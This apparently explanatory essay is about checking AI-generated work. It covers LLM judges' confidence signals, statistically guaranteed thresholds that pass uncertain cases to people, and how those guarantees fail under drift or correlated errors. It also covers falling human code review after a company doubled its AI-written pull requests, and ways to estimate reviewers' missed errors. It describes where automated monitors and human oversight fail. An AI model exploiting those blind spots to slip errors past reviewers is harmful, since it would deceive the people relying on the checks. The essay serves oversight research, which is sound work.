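Word probabilities work better when the model has to give a one-word verdict. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model read records of agents' work and say whether the agent had succeeded, and used the probability of its answer as its confidence. With a limit of 10% on the share of wrong rejections, the trained model could reject as failures 30% of the records in a collection of tool-use tasks and 59% in a collection of web tasks.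 Before training, the figures were 0% and 51%. So a company can't assume that a signal that works on one kind of task will work on another. *SCOPE* (2026) cites a large 2025 study which also found that this kind of confidence varies between models and is sensitive to changes in the material.

Asking the model how sure it is is simpler, but the answer can be almost worthless. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared three measures of models' confidence when judging which of two texts people would prefer. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, first on chatbot answers and then on summaries. The middle columns give the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

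| Measure of confidence | Correct verdict ranked higher, answers | Same, summaries | Average gap between confidence and accuracy, answers | Same, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 64% | 73% | 22 points | 20 points |
| Stated confidence | 55% | 55% | 22 points | 19 points |
| Agreement between simulated people | 72% | 76% | 10 points | 4 points |

The method in the last row uses a form of agreement between repeated answers. Jung and colleagues asked the model the same question five times, each time showing it examples of a different person's choices, and averaged the results. Most of the improvement in the last two columns remained when they replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, so the improvement came largely from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people. The models are now old, and the test concerned preferences, not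 facts.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and repeats the same wrong answer for 40 of them. A reviewer who sees only the claims on which its answers disagree can find at most 60 errors, however many times the model is asked.

A second model can read the text and mark what looks wrong. This is inexpensive, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. If it would normally catch 80% of errors, but misses half of the writer's errors because both models make them, it catches only 40%. Even strong models can be unreliable judges of some kinds of work. Gan and colleagues tested six configurations of leading models, and four couldn't take over any of the work within the error limits. The strongest could reject 70% of the web records but none of the tool-use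 records. No judge did well on one set of software repairs, because the records didn't include the results of the hidden tests that determined whether a repair had worked.

The second model therefore helps most when it can consult something the writer didn't use, such as a library catalogue or a court's website. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system that tries a second way of judging uncertain cases before it gives up on them, which leaves fewer for people to check. For references, a simple search program could do much of this checking and pass on only the works it couldn't find.

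An organisation can also choose what to check by the consequences of an error, and require a person to check every claim of a certain kind, such as every quotation from a court or every figure behind a recommendation. The person then checks even the claims that look safe. After the journalist's first questions, checkers went through the references in Deloitte's report and marked 46 of 140 entries for review. They couldn't find the cited work for about 20 of these. Some of the other problems were trivial, such as a web page that had since been updated. At five minutes each, checking all 140 would take about 12 hours. But such a rule covers only the kinds of error that someone thought of in advance. Checking references would not have caught the wrong sums in the Western Australian report.

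A reviewer can sample at random without predicting where the errors are. Someone who picked 20 of Deloitte's 140 references at random and tried to find the works would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one that later checkers couldn't find. This would have taken less than two hours. If the report had contained only one invented reference, the same sample would have had a 14% chance of including it. A random sample can therefore show that a whole document is unreliable, but it will usually miss a single serious mistake. A client with a few hours could check every quotation and important figure first, then sample the remaining references, and read the whole document more closely if any in the sample were invented.

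### A threshold with a guarantee

Using the confidence signals requires a threshold for how confident is enough. Chow's rule bases the threshold on how harmful a mistake would be, but it needs reliable probabilities, and the judges in the table were badly overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead set the threshold by comparing the model's verdicts with people's.

The method starts with a calibration set, usually 500 pairs of texts for which people have already chosen the better one. The judge model gives a verdict and a confidence for each pair. The method first sets a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the model disagreed with the majority of people on the pairs above it. It then calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for luck in a small sample. If the limit is acceptable, it lowers the threshold and repeats the test, stopping when the limit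 becomes too high.

Suppose a company accepts 10% disagreement and wants 90% confidence. These numbers are invented, and the real method takes smaller steps.

| Threshold | Pairs above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The company should set the threshold at 0.85. At 0.75 the observed rate is still below 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be higher. In symbols, let λ be the chosen threshold, α the accepted rate of disagreement and δ the accepted chance that the calibration set was misleading. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

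*P*(model agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

To save money, the full system starts with a small model and moves to a stronger one only if the first model's confidence is too low. Each of the three models has its own confidence threshold. If none meets its threshold, the system gives no verdict and a person can decide.

Jung and colleagues tested the system on summaries in 1,000 trials, each with a different random calibration set. The target was 90% agreement with people, and the method was designed to reach it in at least 90% of trials.

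| Method | Pairs decided | Trials that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo decides when its confidence is at least 90% | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold set by the observed rate alone | 58% | 48% |
| Three models, thresholds set by the upper limit | 56% | 91% |

The third and fourth methods decided almost the same share of pairs, but the third failed about half the time because it did not account for chance. The statistical correction is therefore worth including, though it looks minor.

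With a million pairs, the system would decide about 557,000 and leave 443,000 for people. Up to 55,700 of its verdicts could differ from people's choices, and the system would still meet its promised rate of agreement. The pairs it leaves are also harder for people. In a separate set of chatbot answers, an average of 82% of people sided with the majority on the pairs the system left to them, compared with 90% on those it decided. One reviewer's opinion is therefore weaker evidence on the pairs that need review, and a company may need two or three people for each.

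The guarantee is about agreement with people. If the people who labelled the calibration set didn't look up the references, a judge could agree with them perfectly and still accept a citation to an invented book. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which develops a similar guarantee, warns against reading it as an "absolute" certificate of correctness.

### When the guarantee lapses

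The calculation assumes that the calibration cases are a random sample of the kind of cases the system will handle. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating the system on answers from one group of chatbots and testing it on answers from others. It still reached its targets in more than 90% of trials, although it decided fewer pairs. But all the answers came from the same website, where users' questions were similar. A company that calibrated its judge on marketing emails and then used it on legal summaries would be making a far bigger change.

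Later research is more cautious about such guarantees. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which they failed when the data changed, unless someone verified them again. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching for drift and recalculating the thresholds when the drift passes a set limit. Recalculating takes little work if the company has recent human verdicts. To get them, it has to keep sending people some cases that the judge would have decided by itself.

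The guarantee can also fail when the calibration cases resemble one another. Gan and colleagues applied the standard calculation to records in which several agents had attempted the same tasks. Attempts at the same difficult task tend to fail together, so eight of them provide much less information than eight attempts at different tasks. With the error limit set at 20%, the calculation approved automatic decisions for 98% of the records. When the researchers redrew the set of tasks many times, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the draws, although the guarantee allowed at most 5%.

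Claims from the same document have this problem too. Suppose a company calibrates a judge on 40 claims from each of 25 reports, or 1,000 claims. If *m* is the number of claims per report and ρ the correlation between errors in the same report, a standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.25, as in Gan and colleagues' tool-use tasks, this is 10.75. The 1,000 claims then give as much information as about 93 independent ones. The company would learn more by checking 5 claims in each of 200 reports, which would give as much information as 500 independent claims.

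Gan and colleagues' own solution is to resample whole tasks. Their program repeatedly draws a random set of tasks, allowing repeats, recalculates the error rate each time, and approves a threshold only if the rate stays within the limit in nearly every draw. The guarantee held in all their simulations, including those with only 20 tasks. Because the method is approximate, they also checked each threshold on new tasks, and all of them passed. A company could resample whole reports in the same way.

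### Twice as many changes to the code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or refuse before the change joins the main program. In June 2025 a software company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of these changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

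The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The table combines the study's growth figure with its review rates to give approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
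| A person reviewed it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests at the end, up from 19%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before. As with users' approvals of an agent's commands, an approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change.

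The queue for careful review also slowed down. Before the increase, 90% of changes that got a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. At the worst point this took 114 hours, and in 2026 it still took about 73. The company's overall times improved because it used AI reviews and automatic approval to let more changes skip the queue.

Even so, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps human review had been preventing few of the errors that lead to reversals, or automated reviewers caught them just as well. He and colleagues reasonably take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

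The reversal rate doesn't show whether the code is as good as before, because developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best fix. They may never notice a security hole, and they often repair a fault with another change. Bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI. However, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

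The number of failures can also rise while the share of changes reversed stays constant. If 20 of 1,000 changes are bad enough to reverse, 2,000 changes will include 40 bad ones at the same rate, and customers will experience twice as many faults. The reversal rate doesn't count code that works but is hard to understand, which may make later changes slow and risky. Much of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended.

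The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so it may not be typical, but reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46% for other changes. AI-written code can't be the whole explanation, since comments fell for both kinds. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes that a person made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

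### How many errors reviewers find

These three studies of code measure how much attention reviewers give, but a reviewer can write many comments and still miss the serious bug. The evidence on how many errors people find in AI-written text is more encouraging when they have something to compare the text with. In the review of medical notes drafted from speech, clinicians removed nearly nine tenths of the significant errors. They had been in the room and could compare the notes with what they had heard, but an official who hasn't read the sources of a consultant's report can't check it this way.

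Even people who are looking for a particular kind of error will miss some. Deloitte's report gave the same wrong number for an ombudsman's report in five footnotes. In the DEWR spreadsheet, the checkers marked three of these footnotes for review and two as accurate. Five footnotes are too few to give a general rate, but the checking was inconsistent even though it was careful, came after a scandal, and covered one simple fact at a time.

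An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two people check the same text separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that they find about half of all errors. If half is 10, the text contains about 20. Together the two found 16, so about 4 remain. The general formula is

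total errors ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

This estimate assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, both lists will contain the same easy ones and the estimate will be too low. Adding a few known errors before the review, such as an invented reference or a bug in a test copy of the code, gives a separate check.

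He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. For example, a change to a button's colour could go through after automatic tests, but a person would have to read any change to payments, passwords or the deletion of customers' data. The company could then have two people independently review a random sample of the changes it had let through.
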